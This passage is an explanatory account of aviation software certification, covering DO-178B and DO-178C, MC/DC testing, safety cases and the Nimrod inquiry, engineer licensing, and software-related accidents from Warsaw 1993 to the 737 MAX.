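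A committee began work on DO-178B in the autumn of 1989 and published it in December 1992. It was a complete rewrite, with more levels than before and tables that listed the objectives for each. The largest change was that it set objectives instead of prescribing methods. A rule that prescribes a method might require programmers to meet and go through the code line by line. Under DO-178B, the developer has to show that the code complies with its requirements. The standard suggests activities that would satisfy the objectives, but the developer can use others if the authority agrees.

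RTCA and EUROCAE approved work on the next version, DO-178C, in December 2004, and their joint committee met from March 2005 until November 2011. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, describes how the members decided what they could change. The industry thought that DO-178B had struck a good balance between effort and confidence, so the aim was to update it "without raising the bar". An early directive told the committee to change the text as little as possible. After many procedural discussions, a replacement directive allowed whatever changes current practice required, provided that the new version stayed compatible with the old.

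Some members wanted a more radical change. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* reports early discussion of requiring safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The consensus was against requiring them, because DO-178B had been successful and the new version was not supposed to make certification harder or easier.

The need for consensus could limit improvements to the standard, as it did with timing. Flight software must finish each calculation before its result is due, so developers need to know the longest time it can take. Under DO-178B, reviewers checked this by examining the source code. Pothon considers that acceptable for when programmers wrote mostly in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, but obviously inadequate for modern programs. One proposal would have moved the check to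 testing. After much discussion, the committee kept it in the source-code reviews, but added that reviewers should consider the effects of the compiler and hardware and that some tests might also be necessary.

DO-178C did fill several gaps. Developers often keep settings in a separate file so they can change them without touching the program. Authorities had dealt with such files case by case, but DO-178C added objectives for checking that a file is correct and complete. It also has fuller guidance on using a program's past service as evidence. The developer has to show that the earlier use was relevant and that the records of problems are adequate, but the guidance doesn't specify how many hours of service are enough.

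### Following one requirement

Suppose that an airliner has spoilers, which are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown. They destroy most of the wing's lift, so the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes can grip. The same panels could cause a crash if they rose just before landing. (The requirements below are made up, and simpler than real ones.)

The safety engineers begin with the whole aircraft. They follow two industry guidelines, ARP4761 for safety assessment and ARP4754 for system development, and consider what would happen if each function stopped, went wrong or activated unintentionally. If the spoilers stay down after landing, the aircraft takes longer to stop, but if they rise in flight, the result could be catastrophic. Software that could raise them in flight is therefore Level A. The engineers then give the software developers a system requirement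 that the spoilers must extend only after touchdown, and only if the crew has armed them.

The developers turn this into a high-level requirement, which describes what the software does but not how. Here, the software must command the spoilers to extend when the crew has armed them and either the landing gear is carrying weight or the wheels are turning at landing speed. A reviewer checks that the high-level requirement is accurate, complies with the system requirement, and is consistent with the other requirements. From Level C upward, it must also be verifiable. "Extend promptly" would fail because no test could settle what counts as prompt, but "extend within 0.3 seconds" would pass.

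The developers may need to add a requirement that nobody gave them. For example, electrical noise could briefly look like a turning wheel, so they might have the software ignore any wheel signal that lasts less than a tenth of a second. DO-178 calls this a derived requirement. The developers have to explain why it exists and send it to the safety engineers, who can work out whether a delay of a tenth of a second would matter on a short runway. Without this step, a programmer could change the aircraft's behaviour for a sensible reason and no one responsible for safety would know.

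Next come the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from directly. They would specify which sensor supplies the wheel speed, in what units, and what to do if two sensors disagree. At Level C and above, a reviewer compares the low-level requirements with the high-level ones, then compares the code with the low-level requirements and the design.

Testers also derive the expected results from the requirements, because deriving them from the code would make errors in the code look correct. They test both ordinary cases and abnormal ones, such as a sensor reporting an impossible speed. Some developers had treated the abnormal cases as extras outside the requirements, but DO-178C clarifies that these tests need requirements too, since otherwise nobody has decided how the software should respond.

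Traceability means keeping recorded links between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. DO-178C explicitly requires these links to work in both directions. A reviewer can follow them forward to find a requirement that nobody implemented or tested, or backward from a piece of code to find a function that no requirement calls for. An engineer who later changes the landing speed from 70 knots to 60 can also use the links to find which code and tests need attention.

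The links are useful only if everyone knows which version of each item the links refer to. Configuration control therefore requires developers to label every version, record problems, review changes, and keep old versions so that they can rebuild them. They must also control their tools, because a different version of a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, may produce slightly different instructions from the same source. Another check ensures that only an authorised version is loaded into an aircraft.

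Some checks must be independent, which means that the person who checks an item cannot be the person who produced it. At Level B, for example, someone other than the programmer has to show that the code complies with the low-level requirements. Separate quality assurance staff make sure that the developers followed their plans, and the authority or its representative reviews the evidence. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* counts 43 of the standard's 71 objectives as verification objectives.

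### Measuring how thorough the tests were

After testing every requirement, the testers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision, such as whether to extend the spoilers, come out both true and false. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

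The spoiler decision is "A and (B or C)", where A means the crew has armed the spoilers, B means the landing gear is carrying weight, and C means the wheels are turning at landing speed. The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but testing four of them is enough for MC/DC. In the table, TTF means that A and B are true and C is false.

| Test | A: armed | B: weight on landing gear | C: wheels turning | Do the spoilers extend? |
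|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so this pair shows that A alone can change the outcome. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests. Ten conditions therefore need at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

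Suppose the programmer got the comparison for wheel speed backwards, so the program treats stationary wheels as turning and vice versa. TTF and FTF would still give the right answers, and they are enough for Level B because the decision is true in one and false in the other. MC/DC requires at least one more pair to isolate C. That pair includes TFF, which describes an aircraft coming in to land with its spoilers armed. The spoilers should stay down, but the faulty program extends them, and the tester sees the mistake.

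MC/DC can also miss mistakes. Many programming languages read "A and B or C", without brackets, as "(A and B) or C". If the programmer forgot the brackets, all four tests in the table would still give the right answers and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. But the spoilers would rise whenever the wheels were turning fast, armed or not, which could include every take-off. A tester who isolated A with TFT and FFT would have caught this, because FFT should leave the spoilers down. A tester who worked from the words "only if the crew has armed them" and tested unarmed spoilers with the wheels turning would also have caught it. Full coverage shows that the tests reached every condition in the code, but whether they were the right tests depends on the requirements and on people reading them carefully.

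Sometimes a condition appears twice in one decision, so a tester cannot change one occurrence and hold the other fixed. DO-178C officially permits a variant of modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) called masking MC/DC, in which other conditions may change as long as they cannot affect the outcome. Certification authorities had already accepted this variant in practice.

### Three purposes in one objective

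Rushby finds three purposes in the MC/DC objective. The obvious one is to make testing thorough. Another is to force developers to write detailed requirements, because the tests must come from the requirements and also exercise every branch of the code. If the low-level requirements for the spoilers did not mention disagreeing sensors, no test would cover the code that handles them, and the developers would have to add the requirement.

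The third purpose is to find code that nothing can reach. Suppose a programmer left in a routine for raising the spoilers in a hangar. No requirement covers it, so no test runs it, and the coverage report shows a gap. The developers can delete the routine, or write requirements for it and show that it cannot start in flight. Leaving it alone would be unwise, because code that seemed unreachable has sometimes turned out to be reachable in circumstances the requirements did not cover.

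These extra purposes matter when someone proposes to replace MC/DC with a newer method. A tool that generated tests from the code might exercise every condition with much less effort. But its tests would not depend on the requirements, so they would not reveal a missing requirement, and they might run the forgotten hangar routine without anyone asking why it was there. DO-178B let developers use an alternative that met the "intent" of an objective, but it did not state the intent of most objectives.

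Developers of Level A software must also check any instructions the compiler adds that don't correspond to the source code. If they measure test coverage on the source code, the tests might never run these instructions. DO-178B mentioned this check only in its text, where developers often misunderstood it. DO-178C added it to the table of objectives, for Level A alone, and extended it to instructions added by other tools that help produce the final program.

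### Tools and newer methods

Developers usually test the program that a compiler produces rather than try to prove the compiler free of faults. This testing catches the compiler's mistakes along with their own. To rely on a tool without checking its output, they must qualify it, which means showing that it is trustworthy enough for that use.

DO-178B had two classes of tool. A development tool, such as a compiler, can put a mistake into the aircraft's software, while a verification tool can only fail to notice one. These classes did not account for verification tools whose results justify dropping other work. For example, a developer might use an analysis tool to show that no routine in the program ever calls itself, and therefore remove the checks that stop the program running out of memory. The tool has not written any of the software, but a mistake in its analysis could leave the aircraft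 without a protection. DO-178C has a separate category for such tools. A tool's category and the software level together determine which of five qualification levels applies. The four most demanding are roughly equivalent to Levels A to D for the aircraft's own software, so qualifying a tool can be as much work as certifying a program.

Three supplements adapt the objectives to methods that had matured since 1992:

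- **Model-based development**, where engineers draw a precise model and a tool generates code from it. This blurs the line between requirements and design, on which many objectives depend.
- **Object-oriented programming**, which organises a program around types of things and lets new types take over the behaviour of old ones. It can be hard to tell in advance which code will run, so the supplement has an objective for showing that a new type can safely stand in for an old one.
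- **Formal methods**, which use mathematical proof. DO-178B allowed proof in principle, but it used the word "test" so often that developers had trouble getting credit for anything else. Under the supplement, proof can replace some tests if the method may raise false alarms but never misses a fault of the kind it looks for.

### Levels and tables in other industries

Other industries also grade software by the harm it could do, but their standards cover methods in more detail. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment in industry, has four safety integrity levels. ISO 26262, which adapts it for cars, has levels A to D, with D the most demanding. Car engineers choose the level by considering how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and whether the driver could keep control. Both standards list techniques in tables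 and grade how strongly they recommend each one at each level. For example, both give MC/DC their strongest recommendation only at the top level. A developer who omits a strongly recommended technique is expected to justify the choice. The tables are convenient for inexperienced companies and quick for assessors to check. But a company can work down the list without considering which mistakes each technique would catch, and a new method is missing from the tables until a committee adds it. IEC 61508 does give each level a range of failure rates for the complete safety function, but it has the same gap as DO-178, because nobody has shown that the recommended techniques bring software within that range.

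### The reasons that nobody wrote down

Rushby objects that the committee that wrote DO-178B never recorded how meeting the standard's objectives makes an aircraft safe. When a committee debates what evidence to require, it is in effect building a general safety case for all aircraft software, but it publishes only the list of evidence. A developer with an unusual system can then satisfy the list and still miss something, because nobody can look up what the evidence was supposed to establish.

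The DO-178C committee had instructions to write down the reason for each objective. Pothon reports that the committee planned to do this early, which would have helped settle arguments over the main text, but did not finish in time. A companion document gives the reasons briefly.

C. Michael Holloway and Patrick Graydon of NASA tried to reconstruct the standard's argument afterwards, in work for the FAA that began in 2012. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) lays out the argument as a tree of claims, each with its supporting evidence. Holloway and Graydon used the standard's own words wherever they could, avoided guessing at reasons, and finished the tree before judging whether it was convincing. The FAA's former chief scientist for software reviewed the early versions, and nobody at two public presentations expressed strong doubts that the tree matched the standard.

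For Level D, the main argument is that the high-level requirements properly express the system requirements and that the finished program satisfies the high-level requirements. A second argument is that the evidence for the first can be believed because the developers planned the work, checked their tests, controlled their versions, had quality assurance, and kept the authority informed. Higher levels add to both arguments, but everything Level A adds to Level B supports the second. These additions give the authority more reason to believe that the program is correct without changing what counts as correct.

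Holloway and Graydon use the reconstruction to answer a common criticism, that DO-178 confuses correctness with safety. A correct program can be dangerous, as the railway barrier with the twenty-second warning shows. They reply that the standard relies on a separate safety process to write requirements that cover everything needed for safety, and to assign the right level. If that process is carried out correctly, a program that meets its requirements is also safe.

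This defends the standard's logic well, but it makes the rest of the argument depend on work that DO-178 does not control. If the safety engineers wrongly assumed that the wheels always start turning at touchdown, the developers would faithfully implement the mistake. The separate process was also less established in 1992 than the argument suggests. Pothon notes that the committee had no guidance on developing whole aircraft systems when it wrote DO-178B, and the first edition of ARP4754 did not appear until 1996. Holloway and Graydon themselves question whether the two processes can remain separate as software takes over more functions and becomes more closely connected to the rest of the aircraft.

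Holloway and Graydon had less success with the individual objectives. Level D requires reviewers to show that high-level requirements are compliant, accurate, consistent and traceable. The standard doesn't define "accurate", and neither it nor its companion document explains why these properties are enough, so Holloway and Graydon could write only that showing them "is sufficient for Level D software". The tree has similar statements in many other places where a reason should be. They also could not find out why the same requirements need to be verifiable at Level C but not at Level D.

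They thought guessing would have made things worse. The DO-178C committee had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but its members disagreed, sometimes intensely, about why, and disagreed even more about which objectives belonged at which level. This is a more serious problem than poor record-keeping, because there may never have been a shared argument to record. Engineers' agreement on a precaution is evidence in its favour even when their reasons differ, but it gives little help to someone who wants to replace the precaution or apply it to a new kind of software.

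Holloway and Graydon conclude that the general argument seems adequate, but that nobody can judge the supporting arguments without the details of a real project, such as its requirements and test results. They therefore see some wisdom in the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product.

Their work also contributed to the Overarching Properties, an alternative to DO-178 that the FAA has been sponsoring. A developer would argue that a system has three general properties: its specification captures what people actually need, the system meets that specification, and anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm. The developer would have to write out the reasoning that DO-178 leaves unstated. Daw and Holloway have since defended the properties against the complaint that they are too abstract to be practical. The approach would be optional, and DO-178C remains the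 current standard. According to Rapita, no major revision was planned as of June 2026.

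## Who was trusted to judge

DO-178 sets out what developers of aviation software must show. A government authority decides whether the software is fit for passenger aircraft, although the manufacturer's own employees review much of the evidence. British defence officials came to rely on a written argument for a system's safety, which independent assessors could challenge. Texas tried licensing software engineers individually, as American states do with bridge designers.

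### Approval of the whole aircraft

The FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and approves software only as part of one of them. As Rushby describes the process, the FAA first settles the certification basis for a new type, which is the set of regulations and any special conditions that apply. The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance, explaining how it will satisfy them. For software, this usually means following DO-178. The FAA and the manufacturer therefore agree on the terms before most of the work begins.

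The FAA has good reason to judge the whole aircraft, since a program that works safely in one vehicle can fail in another, as the Ariane navigation software did.

Manufacturers now buy many of their systems from subcontractors, and Rushby points out in *Scientific Certification* that neither the manufacturer nor the authority can then see far into the designs. Suppliers would like an authority to approve a component once, so that they could sell it to several manufacturers. Rushby thinks there is a strong case for this, but he calls it a research problem because components can affect each other through the aircraft as well as through the data they exchange. For example, two programs that never communicate can still interfere if one moves a control surface while the other is holding the aircraft level.

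### Checkers on the company's payroll

Checking that a developer has met every objective in DO-178 takes a lot of work. European authorities charge manufacturers a fee for it. The FAA does not, and has relied instead on Designated Engineering Representatives, engineers who work for the companies but are individually approved by the FAA.

These representatives follow a project throughout and normally hold four Stage of Involvement reviews, covering the plans, the development work, the testing and the finished product. The early reviews matter most when something is wrong with the method. If a company plans to work out its expected test results from the code instead of the requirements, a reviewer who reads the plan can object before anyone has written a test. If the only inspection came at the end, fixing the same problem would mean repeating months of work, and the company would have a strong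 reason to resist.

Defenders of the arrangement say that an insider knows the system better than a visiting official could, and that the FAA gets far more people to do the checking. The obvious objection is that representatives have divided loyalties, because reporting a serious problem may delay a project that colleagues have worked on for years, at a company that decides the representative's pay. Knowing the system better helps a representative find a problem but gives no extra reason to report it. The arrangement therefore needs companies that want to hear bad news, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes later cast doubt on whether the FAA could count on that.

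Evaluators also disagreed with one another. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) reports that different organisations applying the DO-178B standard got very different results. One evaluator might accept a completed checklist while another listed numerous deficiencies based on personal experience, and the standard gave no way to decide who was right. Most evaluators came from industry and had good practical experience, but they rarely had formal qualifications in software engineering.

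The authorities responded with more guidance and special training. Results became more uniform, but the process became more prescriptive, which partly undid DO-178B's move from prescribing methods to setting objectives. It is hard to let developers choose their own methods and still expect two reviewers to reach the same verdict.

### From required proof to required argument

Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) at first prescribed how suppliers should check safety-critical software. Its interim Defence Standard 00-55, issued in 1991, required them to use formal methods, that is, mathematical proof. A companion standard, 00-56, covered hazard analysis. Unlike testing, proof can cover every possible run of a program, but it cannot reveal a hazard that the specification omits.

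In 2004 a new issue of 00-56 replaced both standards. Suppliers could now choose their own methods, but they had to produce a safety case. In the general pattern Rushby describes, the developer states explicit claims, supplies evidence, and explains how the evidence supports the claims. Independent assessors then judge all of it.

A safety case requires developers to explain why their product is safe. Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, gives two reasons for this approach. Developers know more about their products than regulators do, and the reasons behind prescribed requirements are often missing.

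Here is one piece of a safety case for a radiotherapy machine with two beams. It is hypothetical and much simplified.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The beam cannot exceed the electron-treatment current unless the X-ray target and filter are in place |
| Argument | Any higher current has to pass through a switch that only the target and filter can close, so no command from the program can override it |
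| Evidence | Circuit drawings, an inspection of the installed machine, and tests in which the program requested X-ray current at every turntable position |

An assessor can now ask what happens if the switch sticks closed, or if a technician bridges it during maintenance and forgets to remove the wire. The developer would have to add a claim about each possibility and find evidence for it. If the same drawings and test results had been compiled to satisfy a standard, nobody would have had to write down that a patient's life depended on that switch opening.

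Setting out the argument also shows whether extra evidence is worth anything. Standards generally require more kinds of evidence at higher levels, which Rushby thinks rests on an unstated belief that different methods fail independently. He is suspicious of that belief because experiments had shown that separately written programs do not fail independently. Even a long run of successful tests can mean either that the program is very good or that whatever checks its outputs is missing the errors. Rushby notes that, with some starting beliefs, further successes lower confidence in the checking more than they raise confidence in the program.

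Safety cases have weaknesses too. A standard contains an industry's accumulated experience and sets a minimum that most systems built to it will exceed. Someone writing a safety case for an unusual system can tailor it to that system and use new methods, but has less collective experience to draw on. The assessors also need enough skill to find flaws in an argument they have never seen before.

### The burden of proof

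The 2007 National Academies study examined how to make software dependable and how to be sure that it is. It found that nobody had good data on how often software fails, how well different development methods work, or whether certification helps.

The FDA produced one of the few counts of software failures. It attributed 242 of the 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, or 7.7 percent, to faulty software. In 192 of those cases, programmers had introduced the defect in a later change to the software. These figures support the demand that AECL retest the Therac-25's program after every change. But they cover only reported faults, and the committee thought the real number of software failures was probably much higher.

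The National Research Council committee considered software "guilty until proven innocent". It called claims of extraordinary dependability unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible, when they rest only on having followed a process. This criticism applies more directly to IEC 61508, which attaches failure rates to its levels, than to DO-178, whose drafters declined to do so.

The committee's best evidence that outside certification can fail came from computer security. Under an international scheme called the Common Criteria, a vendor typically hires a contractor to prepare the required documents and tests. Separate evaluators then read them, but they often work for another department of the same contractor. Windows 2000 passed an evaluation that cost many millions of dollars, at the highest level that commercial products usually attempted. For its successor, Windows Server 2003, Microsoft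 analysed likely attacks and used tools that search code for mistakes. The new system had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities of Windows 2000, even though it had not yet been evaluated under the scheme.

This is only one comparison, and a member of the committee had taken part in the work at Microsoft, but the explanation is convincing. An outside review adds little if the reviewers don't look where the faults are, and these evaluators concentrated on security features, such as the controls on who may open a file, while attackers looked for coding errors anywhere in the system.

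The National Research Council committee proposed that developers make a "dependability case", which is much like a safety case but can cover other properties too. Developers should state exactly what they claim and under what conditions, and support it with analysis as well as testing. The committee expected this to be affordable only if each critical property depended on a few small components. It also wanted accident investigators to include software experts and, where possible, to publish the software with their reports. Software companies commonly disclaimed liability for defects, but the committee thought no software that came with such a disclaimer should count as dependable, and that someone should always be explicitly accountable if software fell short of its maker's claims.

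The committee said that developers had used the elements of this approach successfully for more than a decade, but it had no data comparing them with the alternatives. Its proposal is mainly about who should bear the burden of proof. The lack of data helps that argument, because if nobody knows which methods produce safe software, a developer's use of an approved method is a poor reason to trust a particular program.

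### The Nimrod safety case

Two years later, an inquiry showed how badly a safety case could go wrong. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a hot-air duct. Software played no part, but the aircraft had a completed safety case, whose purpose was to find hazards like this one.

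The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister specialising in aviation, to investigate the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to his summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, work on the aircraft's safety case lasted from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the MOD team responsible for the Nimrod did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

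BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct. It deliberately did not tell its customer how many it had left this way. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The MOD team then classified the duct hazard as "Tolerable". In November 2004, during this work, a duct of the same kind had burst on another Nimrod.

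Haddon-Cave found that almost everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. In a passage quoted in Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, he called the safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He concluded that if the people responsible had done the work with proper care, they would have found the fire risks and the crew would not have died.

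Haddon-Cave also listed twelve faults he had found in military safety cases generally. Some safety cases were too long to read, or treated trivial and catastrophic hazards alike. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote them, auditors checked only whether the writers had followed the procedure, and the documents then sat on a shelf. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that few of the crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base had known the aircraft had a safety case. The inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London had heard similar complaints, including from a former railway inspector who said that auditors "chase paper trails".

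Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, but having the MOD and the armed forces write their own, with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft playing a major part. The documents were to be short and kept up to date. He wanted to call them "risk cases", because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to stop looking for ways in which it isn't. The name did not catch on everywhere, and MOD guidance still uses "safety case". He also recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010.

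The Nimrod case complicates the objection that the FAA's company representatives lack independence. QinetiQ was independent in that it did not build the aircraft, but it had not read the reports. A good judge needs both knowledge and independence, and it is hard to find enough of both in one person. Haddon-Cave proposed bringing the work closer to people with practical knowledge and a personal interest in the answer, while a separate regulator oversaw them.

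One failure cannot settle whether safety cases work. Leveson has criticised them, and Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replied that Leveson gave Nimrod too much weight and that published data, such as those from North Sea oil and gas, did not support her criticism. But supporters also lack strong evidence. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, a paper from around 2020, was still asking how well the methods meet their intended needs and how anyone could find out. Hawkins, in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts that current practice suffers from confirmation bias and from arguments written after the system is finished. He proposes starting with a search for ways the system may be unsafe.

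### Licensing the engineer

A licence makes a named person answerable to the public. A licensed engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose the right to practise, and so has a strong reason to refuse an employer's instructions to approve one. Licensing might have helped software engineers who were divided between loyalty to their employer and duty to the public.

From 1937, Texas required a licence for anyone who used "engineer" as a professional title, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. By the 1990s many programmers there called themselves software engineers without one. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers voted to recognise software engineering as a branch it would license. The board hoped to improve education and practice, and to make it easier for people in such a common occupation to comply with the law.

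Opponents soon went to the Texas Legislature. A bill in the 1999 session would have stopped the board from issuing separate software licences until it had acted on an advisory committee's recommendations. The bill would also have let people certified by a software company, such as Microsoft Certified System Engineers, keep using the title if they stated just as prominently that they had no state licence.

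The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists, came out against licensing software engineers in 1999. Its council considered licensing premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. The council argued that the existing licence had been designed around civil engineering and did not fit the way people develop software, so it might give the public false assurance of competence while excluding many of the best practitioners. According to an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the society set up one task force to assess efforts to define what every software engineer should know, and another, under Nancy Leveson and John Knight, to consider every means of protecting the public from unsafe software, including licensing. The ACM titled its published explanation *Not Now, Not Like This*, which left room for a different scheme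 later.

The ACM's objection was serious. An examiner can test whether a candidate knows how to calculate the load on a beam, because engineers agree on the method and know that it works. If the National Academies committee was right that there was little evidence for any particular way of developing software, a software examiner would often have been testing knowledge of methods nobody had shown to work. Still, a licence could have given engineers a duty to speak up even if the examination was imperfect.

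Supporters eventually got a national exam, which candidates first took in 2013. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that ten state licensing boards wrote in support of it. Professional societies and the Texas board helped develop it.

NCEES, the council that runs the engineering licensing examinations, reported that only 81 candidates took the software engineering examination in its first five sittings, an average of about 16 each time. The council's rules required a review of any examination with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. Only 19 people registered for April 2018, and the council held the last sitting in April 2019.

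IEEE-USA InSight suggests that few software engineers became licensed partly because candidates first had to pass a general examination in the fundamentals of engineering, and many competent software engineers had not studied that material. Those who had could instead take the computer engineering examination, which also covers software. A more basic reason is that most software engineers did not need a licence, because American states generally exempt engineers who work on a manufacturer's own products. The low numbers are therefore weak evidence about whether licensing would have made software safer, since the people whose work mattered most could do it without a licence.

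Software engineers thus became specialists without, for the most part, becoming licensed professionals. Someone who writes flight-control code usually learns the standard on the job, and colleagues check the work before outside reviewers see it. The FAA's approval of a company representative comes closest to a licence because it is granted to an individual, but that individual checks the software rather than writing it. If the software later proves dangerous, the authority can act against the manufacturer or ground the aircraft, but the programmer usually has no licence that it could revoke.

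## How safe certified software has been, and what explains it

By 2014, investigators had not blamed the loss of any airliner in passenger service on a software failure. Rushby had made much the same observation in 2011. Dewi Daniels, an engineer who helped write DO-178C, repeated it in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) for a world fleet of more than 22,000 certified jets. He called the record comforting but surprising, because nobody had published data on how many defects software certified to the standard contains.

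Software's effect on air safety also includes the crashes it has prevented. Accidents in which pilots lost track of their position and flew undamaged aircraft into mountains or the ground used to account for half of all aviation deaths. According to Rushby, a software-based warning system that compares the aircraft's path with the terrain has largely eliminated these accidents.

The record looks worse today because two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after their software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Whether these crashes count as software failures depends on what one compares the software with. The same question arose after the 1993 accident at Warsaw.

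### Software that met its requirements

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew expected a crosswind, so they came in slightly fast and with one wing low, which was the normal technique. But the wind had shifted and was now behind them. The right wheels touched the runway about nine seconds before the left ones, and the tyres skimmed over the water instead of spinning up.

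The A320's software would raise the spoilers only if both main landing gear legs were carrying weight or the wheels were turning at 72 knots. It allowed reverse thrust, which is also dangerous in flight, only if there was weight on both legs. For those nine seconds the aircraft met neither condition, so it rolled along the runway without spoilers or reverse thrust. It ran off the end, hit an embankment and caught fire, and two people died.

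The program did what its requirements specified, but the people who wrote them had not foreseen a landing on one leg, on a runway too wet for the wheels to spin up. Daniels uses Warsaw to illustrate the usual pattern in a compendium of computer-related airliner incidents, where the software correctly implemented a requirement that was unsafe in some unforeseen circumstance. Rushby goes further and, relying on incident reports and anecdotal evidence, attributes essentially all flight software failures to wrong requirements and none to programming errors.

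The Warsaw aircraft was destroyed, so the claim that software failure had caused no such loss is true only if software that correctly implements a mistaken requirement does not count as having failed. That definition is reasonable for judging programmers, but passengers' safety also depends on the requirements being right.

A Boeing 777 upset near Perth, Australia, on 1 August 2005 fits the pattern less well. The aircraft had a unit that measured its motion with several accelerometers. One had failed in 2001, and the unit had stopped using it. When another failed in 2005, a software fault caused the unit to use the first one's readings again. The aircraft pitched up and climbed about 3,000 feet, losing so much speed that the stall warning went off. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally.

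At Warsaw the software lacked a fact about the outside world, that the aircraft was on the ground. The 777's unit had already detected that the accelerometer had failed, but used it anyway. This could still be called a requirements problem if nobody had specified that a failed sensor must stay excluded. But that requirement concerns the equipment's internal workings, and programmers are well placed to think of it. So the line between a wrong requirement and a wrong program is less sharp than Rushby's count suggests.

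### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose is high relative to the oncoming air, the engine housings add lift that tends to raise it further. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor reported a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the airflow).

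Boeing first designed MCAS for steep high-speed turns that airline pilots almost never make. That version could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when both an accelerometer and the angle-of-attack sensor gave high readings. Test flights then showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the accelerometer condition, because a slow aircraft near a stall does not produce high acceleration. A false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor could then activate MCAS. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS could activate again five seconds later.

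In its hazard analysis, Boeing classified unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within a few seconds, pull back, and use an existing procedure to switch off the stabiliser's motor. The rule that no single failure may lead to catastrophe therefore did not apply, and one sensor was enough. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing had accepted the single sensor because of wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond.

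The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had tested those assumptions. In the simulator, Boeing had made the stabiliser move without reproducing the sensor failure that would cause this. A real failure would also make the control column shake, which warns of a stall, and trigger alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots therefore had only one problem to deal with, unlike the crews of the two aircraft that crashed, who faced several at once.

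Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both, a faulty angle-of-attack reading triggered MCAS repeatedly. The Ethiopian crew switched off the stabiliser's motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel to bring the nose up.

### What the investigators found about approval

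By the time of the MAX, Boeing had an internal unit that approved much of Boeing's own work on the FAA's behalf. From 2009, Boeing, not the FAA, chose the unit's members.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. Boeing had told the agency about MCAS, but the details were scattered among documents, and Boeing had not made clear to everyone who needed to know that it had later made MCAS more powerful. It had also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

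The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Four of Boeing's approvers knew about this, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the approvers who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure. As defenders of company approvers had claimed, the approvers knew more than visiting officials, but their knowledge did not reach those officials.

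Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual members of a company's approval unit, and managers may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose information about systems that can alter the flight path without a command from the pilot. The FAA must also review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates a finding on a critical design feature, a requirement that would have applied to MCAS.

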